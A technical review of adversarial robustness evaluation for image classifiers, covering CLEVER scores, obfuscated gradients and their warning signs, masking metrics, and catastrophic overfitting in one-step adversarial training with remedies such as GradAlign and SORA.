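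Weng and colleagues also counted the images on three ImageNet networks whose score exceeded the $\ell_2$ distance of a known adversarial example. With the least likely class as the target, this happened for 4% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50 and for 25% on Inception-v3, where they found the excess was fairly small. Even a small excess means that an individual score cannot be read as a guarantee. None of these networks used a defence designed to hide its gradients.

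High-dimensional geometry is one possible cause. In a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 5 around the image, more than half of the volume lies further than 4.99 from the centre. The chance that a uniformly random point falls within 0.2 of the image, where attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed, is about 1 in $10^{4294}$. CLEVER therefore samples gradients at very noisy versions of the image and has to extrapolate from them to points closer to the image.

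In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues added a curvature-based version that uses the gradient norm at the image and a sampled estimate of the largest Hessian norm in the ball. On a CIFAR-10 network with smooth activation functions, the average scores for the least likely class were 0.057 with the original version and 0.051 with the new one, compared with an attack distance of 0.310. Neither version gave consistently higher scores, and both depend on finding an extreme value from random samples.

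### Goodfellow's counterexample

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a fragile classifier that receives a very high score. It passes each pixel through a staircase function before an ordinary network sees the image:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x \rceil}{255}.$$

The function rounds each value up to the next multiple of 1/255. Images with 8 bits per colour already consist of such multiples, so their predictions do not change. But the function is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on one. So every sampled gradient is zero, the estimated maximum is zero, and CLEVER returns its maximum score, $R$. An attacker can still change the prediction with about the same perturbation as before.

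A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory does not cover this classifier. Goodfellow replaced each jump with a narrow, steep ramp to make the constant finite. CLEVER's samples for one CIFAR-10 image contain about 1.6 billion pixel values. If the ramps occupy one part in $10^{12}$ of each step, the chance that any of these values lands on a ramp is about 0.2%. CLEVER's estimate of the maximum gradient is therefore almost certainly zero, even though the slope on the ramps is $10^{12}$ times what it would be without the staircase.

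Goodfellow also argued that computers cannot meet the theory's conditions, because finite-precision arithmetic turns every non-constant function into a series of small jumps. A sigmoid unit inside the network can saturate until its computed gradient rounds to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a high score could come from a robust model or from a failed calculation.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is for evaluators who know how the model works. It uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final softmax, and its random samples may lie outside a small region with misleading gradients. Automatic differentiation applies the derivative formulas directly, without comparing rounded outputs. For a staircase function, the evaluator can keep the true function in the forward pass but treat it as the identity in the backward pass, since its output is close to its input. *Obfuscated Gradients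 Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had introduced this substitution as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

To test the reply, Weng and colleagues placed two non-differentiable steps in front of an ImageNet network with 121 layers. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. With BPDA, the average scores on 100 images were:

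| Target class | No transformation | Fewer bits | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second most likely | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19–28%, so they did not make the network look more robust. This answers the staircase example, as long as the evaluator knows about the staircase. It also weakens Goodfellow's general argument about computers, because rounding alone does not make backpropagated gradients zero.

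The reply does not resolve silent failure. Using logits removes only the saturation in the last step, so saturated units inside the network can still make backpropagated gradients round to zero. With BPDA, CLEVER also uses an approximate gradient, whereas the theorem applies to the true one. Weng and colleagues' claim that BPDA safely removes Goodfellow's concerns is therefore too strong. CLEVER can help compare models whose gradients are informative, but only an upper bound on the gradient norm guarantees a safe radius.

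### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Gradients are masked if they do not lead to adversarial examples that exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of a defence makes this unavoidable, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because of a non-differentiable step or numerical instability. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with the ten digits 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves all ten unchanged, so the derivative is zero.
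- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices made when the model runs. One defence resizes each image to a random size and pads it at random before classifying it. The gradient for one random draw can point in a direction that does not work for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise from very long computations. PixelDefend, for example, repeatedly applies a generative model to turn the input into a more probable image. If each of 100 steps multiplied the gradient by 0.9, the result would be about 0.00003 times its original size. With a factor of 1.1, it would be almost 14,000 times larger.

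Each kind of masked gradient needs a different correction. BPDA replaces an unusable derivative with an approximation. For a random model, averaging gradients over many random draws estimates the gradient of the expected output. A change of variables can avoid differentiating through a long computation.

Gradients can also vanish without any defence. A classifier with a Gaussian kernel, one of the models for which Hein and Andriushchenko calculated guarantees, sums a term of the form $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_r\|_2^2}$ for each training example $x_r$. In 32-bit arithmetic, such a term rounds to zero when the exponent is below about −104. For an input far from every training example, the computed gradient is then exactly zero. This gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow, even though moving towards a training example of another class could still change the prediction. Hein and Andriushchenko's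 limit for these classifiers covers the whole ball, so it still holds when the computed gradient at the input is zero, although they describe the limit as not very tight.

Athalye and colleagues then re-evaluated nine defences that the ICLR conference accepted in 2018. All nine came with claims of robustness against attackers with full access to the model, but without formal guarantees. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits that the original papers had set. The table shows four of them, without any added adversarial training:

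| Defence | Dataset | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations such as image quilting | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's robustness below what its paper had claimed.

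The robust accuracy of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training fell from a reported 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone reached about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. There was already a warning sign in the original evaluation, where adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defended network reduced it only to 80%.

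### Signs of masked gradients

That pattern is one of five that Athalye and colleagues recommend looking for. Each sign compares two attacks, one of which should be at least as strong as the other:

| Sign | What it suggests | Why its absence proves little |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterated one | The iterated search got stuck or used poor settings | The same misleading gradient can stop both |
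| An attack without the model's gradients beats one that uses them | The gradients lead the search away from adversarial examples | Gradient-free attacks may be weak |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks do not | The gradient-based search missed examples that exist | Random noise is much less harmful than worst-case perturbations |
| A larger perturbation limit does not increase success | The search does not use the extra room | Accuracy can fall with the limit and still be too high |
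| Accuracy stays above zero with no limit | The attack failed on images that it could have changed | Masking may affect only small perturbations |

The last sign is the clearest. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every image the same label, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%. At a limit of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so every classifier that predicts more than one class has a robust accuracy of zero. If the measured accuracy is higher than these values, the attack must have failed.

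The other signs also prove that an attack fell short if the difference is larger than chance would explain. They do not identify the cause, which could be an unsuitable step size, or show how robust the model is.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested many CIFAR-10 networks with several attacks. The table shows accuracy at 8/255, with a final column for PGD without a perturbation limit. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published variants of adversarial training. The network in the third row had ordinary training with a limit on the size of each weight gradient:

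| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Gradient-free | AutoAttack | PGD, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
| Limited weight gradients | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues) | 88.0% | 68.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 61.5% | 0.0% |

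PGD overstated the robust accuracy of Feature Scatter by 28.5 points, yet most signs of masked gradients were missing. The iterated attack beat the one-step attack, and PGD with no limit on perturbation size made the network misclassify every image. The gradient-free attack beat PGD by only half a point. That could easily be chance, because the accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of only about 200 images.

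The effect of the perturbation limit was a clearer warning sign. When the limit doubled to 16/255, PGD accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 61.5% for Feature Scatter, but from 65.0% to 37.0% for Gowal and colleagues' network. But without a comparable network, an evaluator would not know how large a fall to expect. The network with limited weight gradients showed none of these signs, yet its accuracy was 11.5% under PGD and zero under AutoAttack.

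Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case, but it became common to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that gradients are not masked. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise the use of this test on defences that add random noise to a network. They argue that the test is not conclusive because the five signs do not characterise every form of obfuscation.

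Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, list seven properties of unmasked gradients. Two of these are that more attack steps increase success and that direct attacks work better than attacks transferred from a similar model. They tested for these properties in MNIST networks trained with differential privacy, a method that limits each training example's influence on the weights by capping its gradient and adding noise.

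With a high cap and strong noise, PGD's success rate at a limit of 0.3 leveled off below 100% after about ten steps. An earlier study had taken similar results as evidence that private training also improves robustness. The plateau alone could not show whether gradients were masked, because the success rate would also level off against a truly robust model. Boenisch and colleagues therefore added a gradient-free attack and transferred examples between models, and concluded that some privacy settings cause gradient masking. The same settings produced no plateau on a different network design, so the training method alone does not cause the effect.

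### Metrics for the degree of masking

The signs give yes-or-no answers, whereas Gomes looked for quantities that measure how strongly a network masks its gradients. Four of them are:

- the average $\ell_2$ norm of the loss gradient
- the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations of an image, which is near 1 if the initial gradient already points towards the worst perturbation
- the relative error of a linear estimate of the predicted class's logit
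- the average cosine similarity between the perturbations at successive PGD steps

The table gives the results on test images, with the two middle measures at 8/255:

| Network | Gradient norm | FGSM–PGD similarity | Linearity error | Similarity between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.068 | 0.06 | 3.85 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial training with PGD at 8/255 | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
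| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues) | 0.009 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.021 | 0.48 | 2.01 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.022 | 0.45 | 2.97 | 0.30 |
| Limited weight gradients | 0.101 | 0.12 | 4.63 | 0.06 |

Masked gradients don't have to be small. The network trained with Feature Scatter has almost the same average gradient norm as the one trained with PGD, and the network with limited weight gradients has a larger norm than the ordinary network. In such cases the gradient is misleading because of its direction. Gomes found that the loss of masked networks can rise sharply close to the image and then fall further along the gradient.

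Gomes considers the two cosine similarities the best of the metrics, and they separate Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation from the other adversarially trained networks. However, the ordinary ResNet-18 scores lowest on both, even though PGD reduces its accuracy to zero. A low similarity therefore indicates a strongly nonlinear loss, which is common in undefended networks, and doesn't necessarily mean that an attack will fail.

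Gomes judged the metrics partly by how well they correlate with the difference in accuracy between FGSM and stronger attacks. A strong correlation is unsurprising, because that difference is large whenever a single gradient step is a poor attack, and the FGSM–PGD similarity measures nearly the same thing. Typical values also vary between network designs, so each design needs a reference network known to be robust. A low score is hard to interpret in a network that resists PGD, such as one of Durgule's clothing classifiers. The network may be robust despite its unstable gradients, or PGD may have overstated its robustness.

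Another diagnostic, the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC), checks the point $x'$ where an attack ends. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, it is

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x')\|_1 - (x'-x)^{\top}\nabla_x L(x').$$

This is the largest further rise in loss that the linear estimate at $x'$ predicts within the limit. A value well above zero means the attack stopped too early. A value near zero can mean either that the attack reached a maximum or that the gradient has vanished.

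### TRADES and purification

Gradient masking can also make widely used methods look more robust than they are. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Li and colleagues found this problem in TRADES under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight. They used FOSC to diagnose the masking and added Gaussian noise to the training images to reduce it.

Other TRADES results can still be reliable. For example, Qin and colleagues' TRADES network held up well under a stronger attack. Because the same training method can produce masked gradients in one run and informative ones in another, evaluators need to test each trained network.

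Talluri's own software screens models before running computationally intensive attacks, using FOSC and a measure of how well a network's internal features separate the classes. According to Talluri, 92% of the configurations it flagged had masked gradients. This figure doesn't measure how many models with masked gradients the software missed.

"Imbalanced gradients" can also misdirect AutoAttack's search. Talluri describes work by Guo and colleagues on this problem, which occurs when one term of an attack's loss has a much larger gradient than another. An attack that treats the terms separately outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

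Purification methods try to remove adversarial changes from an image before classifying it. Some use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues traced the apparent robustness of these methods to incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps and to too few random draws. The robustness collapsed once both problems were corrected.

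The evidence on compression is less settled. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, compressed and decompressed ImageNet photographs before classifying them. They compared compression models that aim only to stay close to the original pixels with models that also aim for realism, which fill in plausible details such as the texture of leaves. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy under the most effective attack they tried on each type of model:

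| Compression model | Realism | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Low | 5.19% | 0.24% |
| Hyperprior | Low | 0.98% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC, the realistic counterpart of Hyperprior | High | 11.83% | 6.65% |
| CRDR | Low | 16.30% | 8.60% |
| CRDR | High | 34.50% | 21.18% |
| MRIC | Low | 26.68% | 12.20% |
| MRIC | High | 39.00% | 21.10% |

Earlier claims that JPEG compression is a strong defence do not hold under these attacks. Realistic compression kept considerably more accuracy than JPEG did, and Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking is not the reason. In one check, they replaced the compression model in the backward pass with a smoother network trained to imitate it. If unusable gradients were the main obstacle, this should have made the attack much more effective.

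This conclusion depends on how good the substitute and the search were. Unless stated otherwise, the attacks used 10 steps of PGD, whereas Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations. For MRIC, Räber and colleagues tried only PGD. The accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits on the true robust accuracy. Realism made these attacks less effective, but a stronger attack could narrow the gap between realistic and ordinary compression.

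## When one-step adversarial training breaks the gradient measure

One-step adversarial training depends on the linear estimate. It perturbs each training image with FGSM, which finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient's signs stay the same throughout the allowed region. Training can make this assumption false. In catastrophic overfitting, a network's accuracy against FGSM stays high or rises, while its accuracy against PGD suddenly falls towards zero.

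Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It happened around epoch 23, within a single epoch. The table gives values for test images, and the last row is a cosine between gradients at nearby points:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
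| Accuracy against FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step was enough to find nearly the worst perturbation. An evaluator who used only FGSM would have concluded that robustness had doubled.

Catastrophic overfitting removes a network's robustness on both training and test images. This differs from the gradual loss of robustness on test images that often occurs late in adversarial training, which leaves the network robust on its training images.

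### How the loss surface bends

Each update lowers the loss at the point where a single full-size step ends, without using any points between the input and that end point. The network can therefore reduce its training loss either by keeping the loss low throughout the region or by making it rise and then fall again before the end point.

Suppose that a two-class model has the following losses along the FGSM direction, with distances in units of 1/255:

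| Distance from the image | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before the collapse | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Loss after the collapse | 0.30 | 1.34 | 1.66 | 1.26 | 0.14 |

With two classes, the prediction is wrong when the loss exceeds 0.693. Before the collapse, the model is correct at every distance. Afterwards, it is wrong at distances 2, 4 and 6 but correct at 8, where FGSM lands. The loss at the training point falls from 0.62 to 0.14, while the worst loss rises from 0.62 to 1.66. PGD with steps of 2/255 would move to 2 and then to 4, and the model is wrong at both.

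The linear estimate also fails for the second profile, though it is exact for the first, which is a straight line. The second profile follows $0.3 + 0.7t - 0.09t^2$, so its slope at the image is 0.7 and the linear estimate at 8 is 5.9. The true loss there is 0.14, and the highest loss anywhere along the profile is 1.66. In an image with thousands of input values, the gradient can change direction as well as shrink, grow or reverse as it does in one dimension, so the gradient at the image may give the wrong direction as well as the wrong distance.

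Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a similar pattern in a real network after a collapse. They trained the network with one fixed perturbation size and tested it with FGSM at others. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but remained high at 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network resists perturbations of particular sizes and fails on smaller ones.

The collapse can also occur in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it at 10/255 in a network with a single layer of four convolutional filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise, so tiny changes to the image switched many ReLU units on and changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In the ResNet, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

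### Gradient alignment and the GradAlign penalty

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\right].$$

Each entry of $\eta$ is a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The alignment is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction and 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular. Unlike the local linearity error, the alignment requires no search for the worst point. It also doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths, so in a two-class model the softmax factor that shrinks the loss gradient cancels out.

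Alignment is high at the start of training, which explains why FGSM works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment is at least 0.5 in a very wide one-layer network with random weights, and measured 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18.

Their GradAlign penalty adds a multiple of one minus the alignment to the FGSM training loss. The table gives average results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without stopping training early. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, at the size used in training:

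| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both perturbation sizes. Models trained with it had 44.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, so masked gradients do not account for most of the result. However, the penalty needs double backpropagation and made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone. At 8/255, two-step PGD was slightly more robust and needs only 1.5 times as many passes as FGSM. GradAlign did better at 16/255, where two-step PGD's results varied widely between runs.

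Two-step training can also collapse at 8/255, as Qin and colleagues observed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that their runs avoided this because they used plain sign steps and a learning-rate schedule that can act like early stopping.

The ImageNet results are less consistent. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so there was no collapse for GradAlign to prevent. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start fell to 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM had 20.6%. This reverses the order seen on CIFAR-10, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the runs with other random seeds.

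### Shorter steps or more varied ones

Wong, Rice and Kolter, who named catastrophic overfitting, proposed the random start and thought it helped by training the network on more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every entry of a ten-step PGD perturbation to be $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, which removes all variety in size. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD.

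They attribute the benefit to shorter perturbations. Curvature causes less error in the linear estimate over a shorter step. With a random start, a step of $1.25\epsilon$ and clipping to the limit, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255 instead of 8/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. With the full step of 8/255, it reached 36.35%. All three accuracies are for training stopped before any collapse.

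Teymourian and colleagues object that this cannot explain N-FGSM, which adds more noise and does not clip the total perturbation. N-FGSM's typical change per pixel is about $1.5\epsilon$ if the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, yet the method often avoids the collapse. They argue that variety in step size matters. The PGD experiment shows only that variety is unnecessary when the attack takes many steps, so both explanations could apply to one-step training.

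Their own method, SORA, adapts the step to the curvature. It builds on PertAlign, the cosine between the gradient at the start of the FGSM step and the gradient at the perturbed image. Training already computes the first gradient to construct the perturbation. The second requires only that the backward pass for the weight update continue to the pixels, so PertAlign adds almost no computation. For a small step of size $\alpha$ in direction $v$,

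$$1 - \mathrm{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left\|\frac{(Hv)_{\perp}}{\|g\|_2}\right\|_2^2,$$

where $(Hv)_{\perp}$ is the part of $Hv$ perpendicular to the gradient $g$. PertAlign therefore measures how far the gradient turns along the attack, whereas gradient alignment measures how far it turns in a random direction.

SORA chooses its step size from the same two gradients. Let $r$ be the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start, both measured along the attack direction. If the slope changes at a steady rate, it reaches zero at a distance of

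$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}.$$

In the profile after the collapse, the slope is 0.7 at the image and −0.74 at the end of the step, so $r$ is −1.06. The formula gives 8/2.06, or about 3.9, which is where the loss peaks. SORA replaces the $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant of 0.02, or about 5/255, so its step here would be about 2.5/255. SORA's rule therefore shortens the step when the slope falls but no longer locates the peak. SORA also averages $r$ over earlier batches, caps the result at $2\epsilon$ and, for each pixel value, draws a separate step between zero and the capped result.

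On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at its cap except in a few early batches, so adapting the step cannot explain why SORA avoided the collapse there. SORA's accuracy against ten-step PGD was 48.64%, compared with 48.73% for N-FGSM. On PathMNIST, a set of small colour images of tissue in nine classes, the step changed throughout training. SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM fell to 1.90%.

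The ablation on PathMNIST supports adapting the step size more than varying it randomly for each pixel value. Accuracy against ten-step PGD was 45.56% for the full method, 45.35% without the random steps and 17.23% without the adaptive step size. The method is also sensitive to its constant, since raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced this accuracy to 19.90%. Teymourian and colleagues chose the constant on PathMNIST, which may have favoured SORA there. However, they also searched for better settings for competing methods and found none that worked well across datasets.

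### Perturbed examples whose loss falls

An abnormal adversarial example has a lower loss after the gradient step than before it, although the step was meant to raise the loss. In the collapsed profile, FGSM produces one, lowering the loss from 0.30 to 0.14. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links these examples to the onset of catastrophic overfitting and reports that suppressing them can prevent it. The work, which first appeared in 2023, explains the overfitting as a feedback loop in which training on abnormal examples further distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them.

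Lin's penalty grows with the share of abnormal examples in a batch, and it discourages both the fall in their loss and unusually large changes in their logits. The penalty has not always prevented the collapse. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on PathMNIST, a network trained with it had 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Falling alignment and abnormal examples can be two stages of the same change in the loss gradient. If the slope changes steadily from $a$ to $a'$ over a step of length $\alpha$, the loss changes by $\alpha(a+a')/2$. This is negative only if the slope reverses and becomes steeper than it was at the start. The alignment measures respond as soon as the gradient begins to turn, so they should fall before abnormal examples become common. The feedback loop could still speed up the collapse once it begins.

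Lin also attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let a network resist the training attack without becoming robust. Lin disrupts these shortcuts by perturbing the weights during training. This approach focuses on how the weights come to produce the input loss surface rather than on the surface's shape.

### Drift in the weights

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights and their exponential moving average, which changes more slowly. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout.

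Pan then evaluated the model at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM examples at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along each path. On the paths that ended after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its initial value. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to pull the weights back, and Pan concludes that random variation between batches makes them drift away.

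The flat path and the bent input surface can both exist, because a low loss at the FGSM end points is little evidence of the loss at the points in between. The accounts differ on what causes the collapse. Training pushes the weights towards it if bending lowers the training loss, as in the numerical example, but the weights only drift there if the loss is truly flat along the path.

Pan's evidence does not settle this. In the mathematical argument, Pan assumes that the drift has no steady direction, but acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the case in the measurements. We would expect a steady direction if training favoured the bend. Pan also trained with smoothed labels, which give every class some probability and keep the loss well above zero even for the best possible prediction, so a 7.5% change in the total loss could be a larger share of the loss that training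 can remove. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy on FGSM examples doubled, which suggests that the bend can bring a real gain.

Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their moving average whenever robust accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan applied it to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the logits of clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without these resets. None of the four runs with resets collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. With plain FGSM training, accuracy with resets was only 38.34%, because the moving average eventually drifted too.

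The responsible weights were also hard to isolate. When the parts of the network that had changed most were restored, robust accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%. It had been 40.9% before the collapse. In a deep network, the change seems to be spread over many weights rather than confined to a single filter, as it was in the four-filter network.

### Signals before and during the collapse

The order of events is visible only within an epoch. Measured once per epoch, alignment and PGD accuracy appear to fall together. Measurements between batches separate them:

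| Signal | Timing |
|---|---|
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | Fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before robust accuracy dropped |
| PertAlign and gradient alignment | Began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged |
| Share of abnormal examples | Reacted later than PertAlign and gradient alignment |
| Gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy | Opened during the collapse |
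| Clean accuracy | Rose during the collapse |

The first row comes from Pan's three runs, and the next two from a run by Teymourian and colleagues. The lead times are not directly comparable because the studies used different measures and defined the start of the collapse differently.

The cosines can give a warning because the gradient changes direction as soon as the loss surface curves, while accuracy changes only when the loss crosses the threshold for an error. Images with small margins cross that threshold first. In one of Pan's runs, 16% of the initially robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These had a median margin of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the others.

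A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is a poor warning of collapse, since Pan found gaps of 15 points in runs that never collapsed. Testing with a weak iterated attack can even make the network look more robust. During the collapse, accuracy against PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD defeated the network.

The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions can also stay high when training fails. In one run of the method with the logit penalty, the cosine was still 0.854 at the end of training, and accuracy on validation images was 59.2% against ten-step PGD. On test images, accuracy was 25.6% against 50-step PGD and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the validation images, in which case no measurement on those images would have revealed the problem.

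## Roughness around an input and the stability of confidence

After catastrophic overfitting, a network can be confident in the right class both at an image and at the end of an FGSM step, yet wrong at points in between. High confidence at one input therefore does not show how the model behaves nearby. Neither confidence nor how it changes across nearby inputs depends on the true label, so neither shows whether the prediction is correct.

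### Confidence, stability and correctness

Suppose that a two-class model tells cats from dogs and predicts "cat" for five images. The logit for "cat" leads the logit for "dog" by some amount, and this lead falls at a steady rate in the worst direction. The table gives the probability of "cat" at each image and after a perturbation of length 0.1 in that direction:

| Image | Lead | Fall per unit of distance | Confidence | Probability of "cat" at distance 0.1 | Prediction |
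|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat, slow change | 4 | 5 | 0.982 | 0.971 | Correct |
| Clear cat, fast change | 4 | 60 | 0.982 | 0.119 | Correct |
| Dog that looks like a cat, slow change | 4 | 5 | 0.982 | 0.971 | Wrong |
| Dog after an attack, fast change | 4 | 60 | 0.982 | 0.119 | Wrong |
| Blurred cat, slow change | 0.4 | 2 | 0.599 | 0.550 | Correct |

Four of the images have the same confidence, but a small perturbation reverses the prediction for two of them. Testing nearby points distinguishes these two from the others, but it does not show that the model is wrong about the dog that looks like a cat. The model classifies that image confidently, the region around it is flat, and all its measurements match those of a clear cat.

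Low confidence does not imply instability either. The blurred cat is 0.2 from the decision boundary, while the clear cat whose logits change quickly is only 0.067 from it.

### Measures of roughness

Roughness is rapid variation of the loss or of its gradient among nearby inputs. One way to measure it is to add small Gaussian noise to an image many times and record how much one of the following varies between the noisy copies:

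- the loss, or the confidence
- the norm of the gradient
- the direction of the gradient

A convenient measure of how much the gradient's direction varies is one minus the average cosine between the gradients at two independent noisy copies of the image. It is 0 if the gradient always points the same way and about 1 if the directions are unrelated. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment is similar, but compares the gradient at a noisy copy with the gradient at the original image.

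These measures can disagree completely. The table shows their values for three loss functions of a single input value $t$, with the image at $t = 0$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In one dimension, the cosine is 1 if two slopes have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs.

| Loss | Standard deviation of the loss | Standard deviation of the gradient's size | Variation in direction |
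|---|---|---|---|
| Steep line, $0.5 + 5t$ | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Valley, $0.5 + 50t^2$ | 0.007 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Fine ripple, $0.5 + 0.001\sin(1000t)$ | 0.0007 | 0.31 | 1 |

The loss varies most along the steep line, where the gradient is constant. The ripple hardly changes the loss, but its gradient keeps reversing direction, which could mislead an attack. The result also depends on the size of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, the noisy copies cover only a small part of one ripple, so the gradient's direction hardly varies. Describing a surface as rough or smooth therefore requires specifying both the measure and the noise level.

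Real networks can also rank differently on these measures. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, compared ordinary training with a form of reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its own choices. For each training image, the procedure draws a class, half of the time from the network's probabilities and otherwise at random. It then makes the drawn class more probable if it is correct. Under noise, the gradient's size varied more in the ordinary network, but its direction varied more in the one trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives results for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10:

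| Measure | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Accuracy under Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |
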